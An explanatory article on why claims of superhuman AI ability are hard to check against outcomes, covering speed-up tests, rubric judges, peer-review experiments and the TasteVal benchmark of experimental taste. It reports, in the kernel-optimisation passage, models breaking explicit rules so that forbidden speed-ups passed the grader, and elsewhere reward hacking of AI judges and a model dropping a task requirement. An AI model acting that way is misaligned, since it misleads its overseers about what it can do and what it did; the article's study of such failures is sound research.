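# Superhuman AI Capability Claims That Cannot Be Checked Against Outcomes

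## What does it mean to check a capability against outcomes?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a given kind of task at a given level. Companies that build large language models publish such claims with their releases, and by 2026 some of the claims are of superhuman ability, meaning better than the best available human experts at the same task. For some tasks, anyone with the right equipment can check the claim against results, for example by timing a program the system was asked to speed up or by running its proof through a proof-checking program. For other tasks, such as choosing which scientific problem to work on, advising a government on long-range strategy, forecasting the 2040s or writing a good novel, the results take a long time to appear, occur only once, or are a matter of opinion.

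The difference matters for work on AI itself. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended, and a common worry is that people will no longer be able to check it once the systems become more capable than their supervisors. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, may have the same problem, since some of it also has no quick result.

Both kinds of ability appear in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which argues that AI is already speeding up AI development. With each release, Anthropic's staff give the new Claude model a short training program for a small AI system and tell it to cut the running time as far as it can while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x over the starting code, and by April 2026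 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52x. But Anthropic writes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce the skill of choosing which problems to work on.

Anthropic is unsure whether the skill will appear at all. Even if it did, it would be hard to recognise, because there is no simple, objective way to measure how good a choice of research problem is.

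### The speed-up test

The speed-up test is one of the clearest capability checks, but it still leaves some room for opinion. In the system card (the document that a developer issues with a model to describe its abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes the task as optimising training code that runs only on ordinary processors, without the specialised chips that real training runs need. An expert's reference solution reaches a 4x speed-up, which Anthropic estimates would take a human four to eight hours. Opus 4.5 reached 16.5x. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports nearly equal speed-ups of 69.6x for Mythos 5 and 68.5x for Opus 5. On a harder version, which starts from code that is already well optimised, Mythos 5 reached 8.4x and Opus 5 reached 14.2x.

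Timing the new code shows how much faster it runs, but not what that speed-up means. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. It considers the comparisons between models, and with a human working on the same code, more informative. Anthropic calls the result superhuman, but its human comparison is limited. A skilled researcher reaches 4x in a working day, and a first-rate performance engineer with a month might get much further.

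Anthropic no longer relies on tests of this sort to judge whether a model could replace its researchers. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of the automated research tasks, so the suite could no longer show that the model fell short. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily use of the model, which did not seem close to substituting for them, especially the more senior ones. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still described that model as far from doing so. These judgments may well be right, but staff experience is a different kind of evidence from a timed test.

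### Outcomes, judgements and proxies

An outcome-based verifier scores an output by what happens when someone uses it, while a judgement-based check scores it by what human or AI raters think of it. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe.

| Term | An easy case | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | This model speeds up a given program more than an expert did in a day | This model picks better research problems than the best scientists |
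| Outcome-based verifier | Running a project's own tests on a bug fix | Waiting to see whether a forecast about 2045 comes true |
| Judgement-based check | Raters decide whether a summary mentions every decision in a set of minutes | Raters decide which of two novels is better |
| Proxy | Forecasting error on held-back data, in place of error on future data | Lines of code merged, in place of an engineer's productivity |

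Evaluators often use both kinds of check together. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks before its release. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which is scored by training time. Another tested conceptual reasoning using a dataset of rated arguments, and those ratings are only as reliable as the raters' judgment.

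Readers can easily mistake a success rate based on judgement for a check against outcomes. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Tests could settle much of whether code works. But when Anthropic reports its coding agent's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, it relies on another Claude model to judge whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. That rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

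A proxy and a judgement can give very different estimates of productivity gains. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about 4x as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

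METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12x in informal October polls, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR, relying on benchmark scores, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with the caveat that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement.

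### Scoring an output, scoring a system, training on the score

When people say that an ability "can be verified", they may mean that a check gives the right verdict on a single output, that it gives a fair estimate of how good the system is over many outputs, or that developers can use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. A check can be adequate for one of these purposes and useless for another.

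Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% every day, and an informed weather forecaster says 70% while a lazy one says 50%. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. On a wet day the informed forecaster scores 0.09 and the lazy one 0.25. On the 30% of days that are dry, the informed forecaster scores 0.49 and the lazy one 0.25. A single day can therefore rank them wrongly, but over many days the informed forecaster's average settles near 0.21, which is better than the lazy one's 0.25.

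A proof-checking program can establish whether a mathematical proof is correct, but one accepted proof gives little idea of how often the AI system that wrote it could produce another. Its developers may have tried a thousand problems and shown only the one that worked. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, can also stop measuring a system's ability even when every answer is graded accurately. Anthropic omitted most of its capped-score research tasks from the Opus 5 results because they no longer distinguished between recent generations of models.

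Training is more demanding than either, because it pushes a system, over a very large number of attempts, towards whatever raises the score, including exploiting flaws in the scoring. Anthropic saw a mild form of this in testing. It asked models to speed up a kernel, a small piece of performance-critical code, and forbade certain optimisations in two variants of the task. The software around the model repeatedly encouraged it to consider whether it could do more. With only this encouragement, recent models often broke the rules, and the grader did not reject the forbidden speed-ups. The speed measurements were accurate, but the scores mixed skill with willingness to violate instructions, so Anthropic stopped treating those variants as reliable.

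The cleanest training signals are verifiable rewards, which *RubricHub* (2026) describes as objectively checkable results such as unit tests on code or the correctness of a maths solution. For other tasks, developers commonly use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge marks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that such judges are often imprecise and never change, so a system in training can overfit to them or reward-hack them, meaning it raises its score without doing the task better. A rubric that ranks finished systems fairly well may therefore fail as a training reward.

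Expert judgement can fail as a reward because there is too little of it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) deals with rewriting search queries for an institution with its own terminology and regulatory concerns. A specialist can judge the quality of a rewrite, which is a matter of degree rather than pass or fail, but has far too little time to score as many attempts as training needs. Plentiful judgements can work as a reward even when some are wrong. Early methods for training chatbots relied on people's choices between pairs of answers, and although any one choice might be mistaken, the average over a great many was good enough to learn from.

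### Four ways an outcome can be missing

Sometimes the outcome comes too late to be much use in checking a capability. Research taste includes experimental taste, which is skill at deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and problem selection, which is skill at deciding which questions are worth pursuing. The delay is only a nuisance for experimental taste, because results can arrive within hours or weeks, and Anthropic has begun to score models on it with an AI judge. It is a much more serious obstacle for problem selection, because a chosen problem may take years to succeed or fail. Distant forecasts have the same defect. The answer to a question about 2040 won't be known until 2040, and by then nobody will be using the system that made the forecast. AI systems change quickly, and results on the speed-up test went from 3x to 52x in eleven months.

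Strategic advice produces a single, noisy outcome. A government that follows an AI system's advice in a trade dispute sees how the dispute ends, but not what would have happened had it chosen differently. The ending also depends on luck and on what the other side did, so good advice can be followed by a bad result. Waiting longer does not help, because the government would need to repeat the same dispute many times to separate the effect of the advice from the noise, and it cannot do that.

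In other cases people can measure the outcome only over a short time or in a narrow setting. For example, an experimenter studying persuasion can record whether people changed their answers after a conversation, but it is much harder to find out whether the change lasted a year or persisted after they talked with friends who disagreed.

In biology, a longer task showed a difference between two models that narrower tests had missed. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better, on Anthropic's automated biology evaluations. Anthropic then had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not its near-identical sibling. In its one run, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and audited. In one of its two runs, Opus 5 dropped the requirement to avoid the sibling and delivered 17 unranked designs.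 In the other, it delivered none and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 5 repeatedly getting stuck in loops of checking its own work. Three runs are few, and delivering a design does not show that the protein will bind.

Writing is the hardest of the four to check, because the result is people's judgement and no later event shows that an essay was good. A blind comparison can settle whether ordinary readers prefer a system's stories to those of the best human authors, since their preference is the outcome. But it is hard to say who could confirm a claim that the stories are better than the best critics can appreciate.

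### Above human level

When an AI performs below human level, expert judgment can replace a missing outcome. A supervisor can see that a student's research proposal is hopeless without waiting five years for the results. This works because when the two disagree, the student is usually wrong.

Suppose, as an invented example, that experts answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent of an AI system's. If the system is right 60% of the time, it is wrong in about 86% of its disagreements with the experts. If it is right 90% of the time, it is wrong in 50% of them, and if it is right 98% of the time, it is wrong in about 16%. Without an outcome, nobody looking at a particular disagreement can tell which of these cases applies.

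Grading by agreement with experts has a worse flaw because it can rank a less accurate system above a more accurate one. In the same example, a system that is never wrong agrees with the experts 90% of the time, while a system that copies the experts, mistakes included, agrees with them 100% of the time. Training on that grade would produce a system that copies the experts' mistakes.

Outcomes, where they exist, can settle a disagreement between an AI and human experts. Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world at building such systems had missed these bugs. The reviewer's complaints were provably correct because the bugs had caused incidents. If it had complained that the code was inelegant,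 that would have remained one opinion against another. Difficult benchmarks raise the same problem on a small scale. Anthropic notes that scores often level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or unsolvable, so an answer may be marked wrong because the question is flawed. In mathematics, someone can check by working the problem again.

Experts can often still judge a system's work after it overtakes them at a task, because judging is often easier than producing. Motwani and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap. An engineer who would never have found a bug can usually confirm it once someone points to the line. How far above human level experts can still judge the work surely varies by task. The range is probably smallest for choices such as a research direction or a national strategy, where the judge has to work out years of consequences that haven't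 happened yet.

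## Why might capabilities research become hard to check beyond human level?

Developers are handing more and more AI research to AI systems, so it matters how far people can judge work that they could not have done themselves. The argument that this will become a problem for capabilities research has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Where a task has no outcome-based verifier, a claim about how well an AI system does it rests on somebody's judgement.
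2. Judges are poor at telling good work from better work once both are beyond what the judges could do.
3. Capabilities research needs skills that have no outcome-based verifier, such as choosing which problem to work on.
4. So capabilities research also becomes harder to check as AI systems pass human level.

Two essays supply most of the material for this argument, although both are mainly about alignment research.

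### Which line went up

Many people expect AI to automate capabilities research before alignment research, because capabilities researchers can see whether a score has risen, while nobody can safely test an alignment technique on a superintelligence. An online post, *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, argues that this contrast is too sharp, because the important question in capabilities research is also "which line went up". Researchers can accidentally train on the test questions, or choose a benchmark that makes their method look better than it is. The post's examples are ChatGPT's sycophancy and Llama 4's score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between pairs of answers. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, not the one it released.

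According to the post, researchers can only be sure that a technique was worth inventing once others have adopted it or developed it further, which can take a long time. A company can't wait for its next big training run to find out whether each idea was good, so it has to rely on proxies, which a system can reward-hack during training. Machine learning may still be easier to evaluate than most fields, according to the same post, because researchers get results quickly and can test a method on many benchmarks.

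None of this depends on AI being better than people, since human researchers fool themselves in the same ways. Premise 2 makes the problem worse above human level.

### Three kinds of domain

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), asks how people could get AI systems to match top human experts at alignment research when that research is hard to evaluate. He points out that capabilities researchers have the same difficulty. Models already reward-hack on the kind of coding tasks that capabilities research involves. If a company asked its AI for a plan to build more advanced AI, the AI might give it one that appeals to the company's mistaken ideas.

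Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because such failures also slow capabilities work and give companies a commercial reason to fix them. But he cautions that a failed training run usually does less harm than a failed safety measure, that companies may solve the problem too late, and that alignment research may be harder to evaluate to begin with.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, they check whether a precise measurement improved, such as cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well run or whether an interpretation fits the other data. Experiments and mathematics correct people's answers over time, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating such work. In "conceptual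 research", such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements often persist.

Carlsmith, who notes that he isn't a capabilities researcher, thinks the field has a lot of "number-go-up" research and some "normal science", since researchers also need creativity and taste to form hypotheses and choose between experiments. Parts of it can also be conceptual, a label that a footnote in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* applies to any AI research that neither experiments nor formal methods can evaluate.

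He defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the skill it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research under this definition because it made predictions that physicists could test. Research can still be conceptual if a test exists but isn't available when someone needs to evaluate the work. For example, a proposal for a new model architecture may be conceptual when a company has to decide whether to spend a year on it, and number-go-up once the company has trained the model.

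### Evidence that is neither an outcome nor an opinion

Premise 1 is too strong, because people can find some mistakes without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found such mistakes by looking for answers that contradicted each other. A chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

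Consistency checks can't establish how skilled a system is. A forecaster who predicts that no sports record will ever be broken is perfectly consistent, but the forecasts are useless. Inconsistency doesn't disprove superhuman ability either, since chess engines make inconsistent judgments and still beat every human player.

People can also look at how a system produced its work. In Carlsmith's example, a reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can ask whether its authors have a good reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it. Similarly, researchers could train an AI system on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the result to estimate how well it will do on problems they can't check. That is better evidence than an opinion of the final answer. But someone still has to judge whether the skill carries over to the problems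 that matter, so a weaker form of premise 1 still holds.

### Can judges recognise work better than their own?

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested reviewers' judgement by sending 10% of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on roughly 26% of the papers, while committees accepting a quarter of papers at random would have disagreed on about 37.5%. Only about half of the accepted papers would have been accepted by a second committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the 2021 organisers repeated the experiment and found much the same.

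Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the original experiment, later checked how often the papers had been cited. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they found that rejected papers with higher scores went on to have more impact, but that scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but had trouble identifying strong ones.

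This fits premise 2, but the evidence has limits. Citations are only a proxy for quality, and the scores of accepted papers probably varied less than those of all submissions, which makes any correlation harder to see. The reviewers were also roughly the authors' equals, so the experiments show that judgement is unreliable near the top of the judges' own range, while premise 2 is about work above that range.

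Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions without seeing those answers. Stronger models made mistakes that were harder to spot. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The weaker models tended to make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones could make one early mistake and then reason coherently from it to a wrong answer.

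A judge's approval is less informative when the judge catches fewer wrong answers. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers. If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong ones, an approved answer is right about 92% of the time. If the judge rejects only 17%, an approved answer is right about 82% of the time, so approval adds almost nothing to what people already knew.

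More capable judges did better overall, but not much better on the hardest problems. In maths, accuracy on these problems levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues used models that are now old and small, and every question had a definite answer, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a human expert would judge a research plan in 2026.

A judge may also lack information rather than ability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares AI judges that could see the source material behind an answer with judges that couldn't. On one dataset, the worst judge with the source scored 0.775 and the best judge without it scored 0.587, where guessing would score 0.5. So people may be able to judge work they couldn't do themselves if they have the right evidence. When the work is a choice of research direction, though, the evidence they most need is the result,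 which doesn't exist yet.

### When checking is easier than producing

The main objection to premise 2 is that people can check answers they could never have found, which is known as the generation-verification gap. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computation, but anyone can check them by multiplying. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Sudoku puzzles are also easier to check than to solve, and a large website takes engineers years to build but a visitor only a few minutes to try out.

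Proofs and code are the clearest cases of work that can be easier to check than to produce. A proof-checking program can confirm a proof that no living mathematician could have written. People can often make code easier to check by writing tests in advance. Wei points out that reading someone else's program is tedious, but a good set of tests can check any number of programs quickly.

*The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) describes a June 2026 paper on how to reward coding agents during training, written by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models. The team concluded that no fixed reward keeps working as an agent improves, because the agent also gets better at reward hacking. Developers therefore have to keep improving their checks, including tests.

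Wei also gives examples of work that is harder to check than to produce. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Peer review now has a similar problem. The software researcher Martin Monperrus notes that AI can write a paper in minutes, while reviewers need hours for each one.

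Checking can be slow without requiring exceptional skill. Checking an essay's facts takes time, but more checkers, or AI assistants, would help. More labour doesn't solve the problem of checking a plan whose merit will only show in ten years. Unlike a proof, which contains everything the checker needs, the plan has to be judged on things outside it, such as which technologies arrive and how competitors respond. To judge it today, someone has to predict those things about as well as the planner did. If the planner predicts them better than any human, no human is in a good position to check the plan.

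People can still confirm such a plan's facts, redo its arithmetic and notice if it contradicts itself, so they can often reject a bad one. They would have much more trouble choosing between two competent plans, which is also where the NeurIPS reviewers struggled.

### Does capabilities research need these skills?

Capabilities research depends to some extent on judgments about which targets are worth reaching. In Anthropic's speed-up test, people chose the target and Claude only had to reach it. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* argues that picking the right metric takes research taste even in machine learning.

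Researchers disagree about how much AI research depends on open-ended tasks. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), six participants thought that systems able to pass tests of writing and debugging experiments could significantly automate AI research and development, while two objected that the work relies on more open-ended tasks. The need for good judgement also depends on the cost of trying ideas. A company that can test a thousand ideas cheaply doesn't need to know in advance which one is best. It needs good judgement most when an idea only shows its value in a very large training run, because it can afford few of those.

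### Three conclusions of different strength

The argument can support a weak, a middle or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that people will be unable to confirm some claims of superhuman ability, at least until long after the claims are made. There is good evidence for this conclusion, which requires only that premises 1 and 2 hold for some tasks. It could be true of novels and ten-year plans even if capabilities research turned out to be easy to check.

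The middle conclusion is that AI systems will acquire these skills more slowly than skills with quick, reliable checks. This follows from premise 1 and what Wei calls verifier's law, which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei argues that training works best when everyone agrees what a good answer is and when checks are fast, numerous, consistent and able to show how good each answer is. The middle conclusion doesn't require premise 2, because even perfect human judges are too scarce to provide that much feedback, whether the AI is below or above human level. Premise 3 is needed only to conclude that capabilities research itself will slow down.

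Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has solved them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so this record is little evidence of how AI does on tasks people can't check.

The skills might also transfer. Carlsmith thinks developers may train AI on tasks with precise scores until it becomes good at tasks without them, though this might require much more powerful systems. The middle conclusion is plausible, but the strength of the effect depends on how much the skills transfer.

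The strong conclusion, that capabilities research will become as hard to check as alignment research, depends on all three premises, and premise 3 has to cover most of capabilities research. It also depends on a comparison between the two fields that none of the premises provides. Carlsmith thinks that some alignment research is harder to evaluate than capabilities research.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* comes closest to supporting the strong conclusion, but only for training. Developers can't train an AI on whether its research eventually made superintelligence safe, nor can they wait for the next frontier model before each training update, so the post predicts that both alignment and capabilities research will rely on imperfect proxies. After training, though, a company that doubts its AI's idea for a better model can build the model and see whether people find it more useful, while an alignment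 researcher may have no safe way to run the equivalent test.

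## Can an AI's choice of experiments be scored?

Once the research problem is set, the choice of experiments can be checked against an outcome. If two researchers start with the same question, data and computing time, the one who gets the better result probably ran better experiments. But programming also affects the result. A researcher with mediocre ideas and clean code can beat one with good ideas and a bug, so a test that asks an AI to carry out a whole project measures its programming and its choice of experiments together.

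*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental taste, separates choosing experiments from implementing them by giving each job to a different AI agent. The model under test is the Researcher, which reads the problem, describes an experiment in words, studies the results and decides what to try next, but can't write or run any experiment code. The Coder, which is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, implements the experiment as described and reports what happened. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that dictate code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports in which the Coder offers advice.

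Every task has a numerical score. After each submission the Researcher sees its score on a validation set, which is data for checking progress, but the final result depends on a separate test set whose score the Researcher never sees. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI training, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Time the Researcher spends thinking without using the chip counts only towards the 120 hours.

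Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one example task from outside the benchmark. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about five billion, drawn from raw web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how badly that model predicts good-quality text, averaged over the nine languages with equal weight. The pool holds about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher must therefore decide how often to repeat the Zulu, how strictly to filter the Mandarin, and which of these questions to test with its few training runs.

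Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for the human comparison, all of whom had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature first. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, running each model six times per task.

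### Half the compute, twice the taste

Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste by how much computing it saves. They call their measure the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, and the model has twice the expert's taste.

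Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. The lower-scoring run counts as having used its whole budget, while the higher-scoring run counts only the hours it took to first reach that score. For example, if a model uses its 40-hour budget and finishes below an expert who reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. OpenAI's o1, one of the older models, has a multiplier of 0.07, meaning that experts needed an estimated 7% of the budget, or less than three hours, to match what o1 achieved with all of it. Jaffe and Sherburn combine results with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average out to 1.

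Doubling a Researcher's taste therefore has the same effect as running the same sequence of experiments on a chip twice as fast, which is why people who forecast the pace of AI progress are interested in the number. Owning twice as many chips has a different effect, because a larger cluster allows more experiments at once, while a faster one allows more rounds of learning from the results.

The measure works badly when the model and the expert are far apart. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, the multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score, not on how much further it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5 and convert the result into human units, using other models that they can compare with both Opus 5 and the experts. These conversion ratios vary up to ninefold between tasks. The headline figure for the newest models is an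 indirect estimate of how they compare with people.

### What the models scored

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
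| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

The right-hand column shows how good the final result was, however long it took. A score of 0 matches a deliberately weak starting solution and a score of 1 matches the expert.

Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 times the expert baseline, which is roughly like getting as far in 17 hours as the expert got in 40. Its interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differ so much from task to task. The model refused one of the eight tasks, so its figure comes from seven. The intervals for Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5 all include 1, so those models may be no better than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the trend than in the figure for any one model.

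The trend depends heavily on which measure is used. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant change in that rate.

### Why the two measures differ

A likely reason is that progress on a research problem slows down over time. Suppose an expert reaches half of their final score after 5 hours, 90% of it after 20 hours and all of it after 40. A model that finishes with half of the expert's final score has a compute multiplier of 5 ÷ 40, or 0.125. Finishing with 90% gives a multiplier of 0.5, and matching the expert gives 1. Going from 90% to 100% raises the model's score by only 11% but doubles its multiplier, because the expert spent half of the 40 hours on that last 10%. As models approach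 the flat part of the expert's curve, steady gains in the final score therefore produce accelerating gains in the multiplier.

The results fit this explanation. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the final score rose 1.7-fold and the compute multiplier about fivefold. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, the final score rose only 1.2-fold, but the multiplier rose almost fourfold. Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated the results as if the runs had ended earlier, when the curves should be steeper. With these smaller budgets, the recent doubling time lengthened for the compute multiplier and shortened for the final score, so the two doubling times were closer together. Some of the apparent acceleration since December 2025 may therefore come from the way the multiplier responds near expert level, rather than from a sudden improvement in the models' judgement.

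Both measures are legitimate, but they support different claims. A Researcher that needs 17 hours instead of 40 is very useful to a company with too few chips, though much less useful to one that wants the best possible final result. Opus 5.5's improvement over the weak starting solution was 14% larger than the expert's, and the interval for that figure barely excludes a tie.

Whether a score counts as "superhuman" also depends on which humans took part. The baseline is the best of a handful of attempts per task, and a larger group would probably have raised it. The set-up may also have been awkward for the experts, who had to direct a Coder through written descriptions instead of working in their own code. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their descriptions per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because they lacked detail. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first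 and last ten hours of computing, which suggests that the experts were still learning how to use the system. Rejected descriptions used no computing time, though, so the effect on their scores may have been small.

The models' scores depend on how much reasoning they do. Opus 5 scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. It scored 2.11 in another variant, where Jaffe and Sherburn required it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The same model can therefore score clearly below or clearly above the experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert run $9,123, so the models might do better still if they could spend as much as the experts.

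### What a clean score leaves out

Fable 5.1 beat the experts overall, but they were still better at one part of experimental taste, telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much a result changed when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the starting number that fixes a program's random choices).

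To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from the published literature. It found tuned versions of known recipes, new combinations of known parts and some modified parts, but no wholly new components. There were none among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs either. Human submissions labelled the same way also had none, and 72% of them were combinations of known parts. This may reflect what works in 40 hours on a small problem more than a difference between people and models.

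The clean score helps the models a good deal. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a "messy" version in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and had no validation data to practise on. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually built their own tests to replace the missing one. Opus 4.5 mostly built these tests from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts' scores come from the version with the metric.

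Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that frontier research rarely provides such a clean signal and that researchers usually have to build their own. Their tasks need only one chip, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. The task writers had already chosen the problems, so the tasks don't test the choice of what to study. TasteVal shows that experimental taste can be checked against an outcome when the problem comes with a good metric. It is weaker evidence about research where the metric still has to be found.

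### Predicting which idea will win

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs. Each model saw the description of the experiment and the scores of the earlier ones in the same run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. No predictor could get below about 0.21, because repeating the same training gives slightly different results. The models have now closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

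Other researchers have tested prediction on a larger scale, using the results of published papers as the answers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. For example, a model might predict which of two methods of jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules) would succeed more often. The better idea was the one that won on most of the benchmarks in the paper. The test set had 1,585 pairs, and at least one idea in each pair dated from after June 2024, when the training data of the base model, GPT-4.1, ended.

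GPT-4.1 scored about 52% without further training. It reached 77% after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. Wei's verifier's law would predict this improvement, since past results gave developers thousands of reliable answers to train on.

Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the model as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once and chose the same idea both times would score 50%. Wen and colleagues treated scores near 50% as no better than guessing, but GPT-4.1's 52% could reflect more than guessing. If it had contradicted itself on a fifth of the questions, for example, it would have been right on about 65% of the rest.

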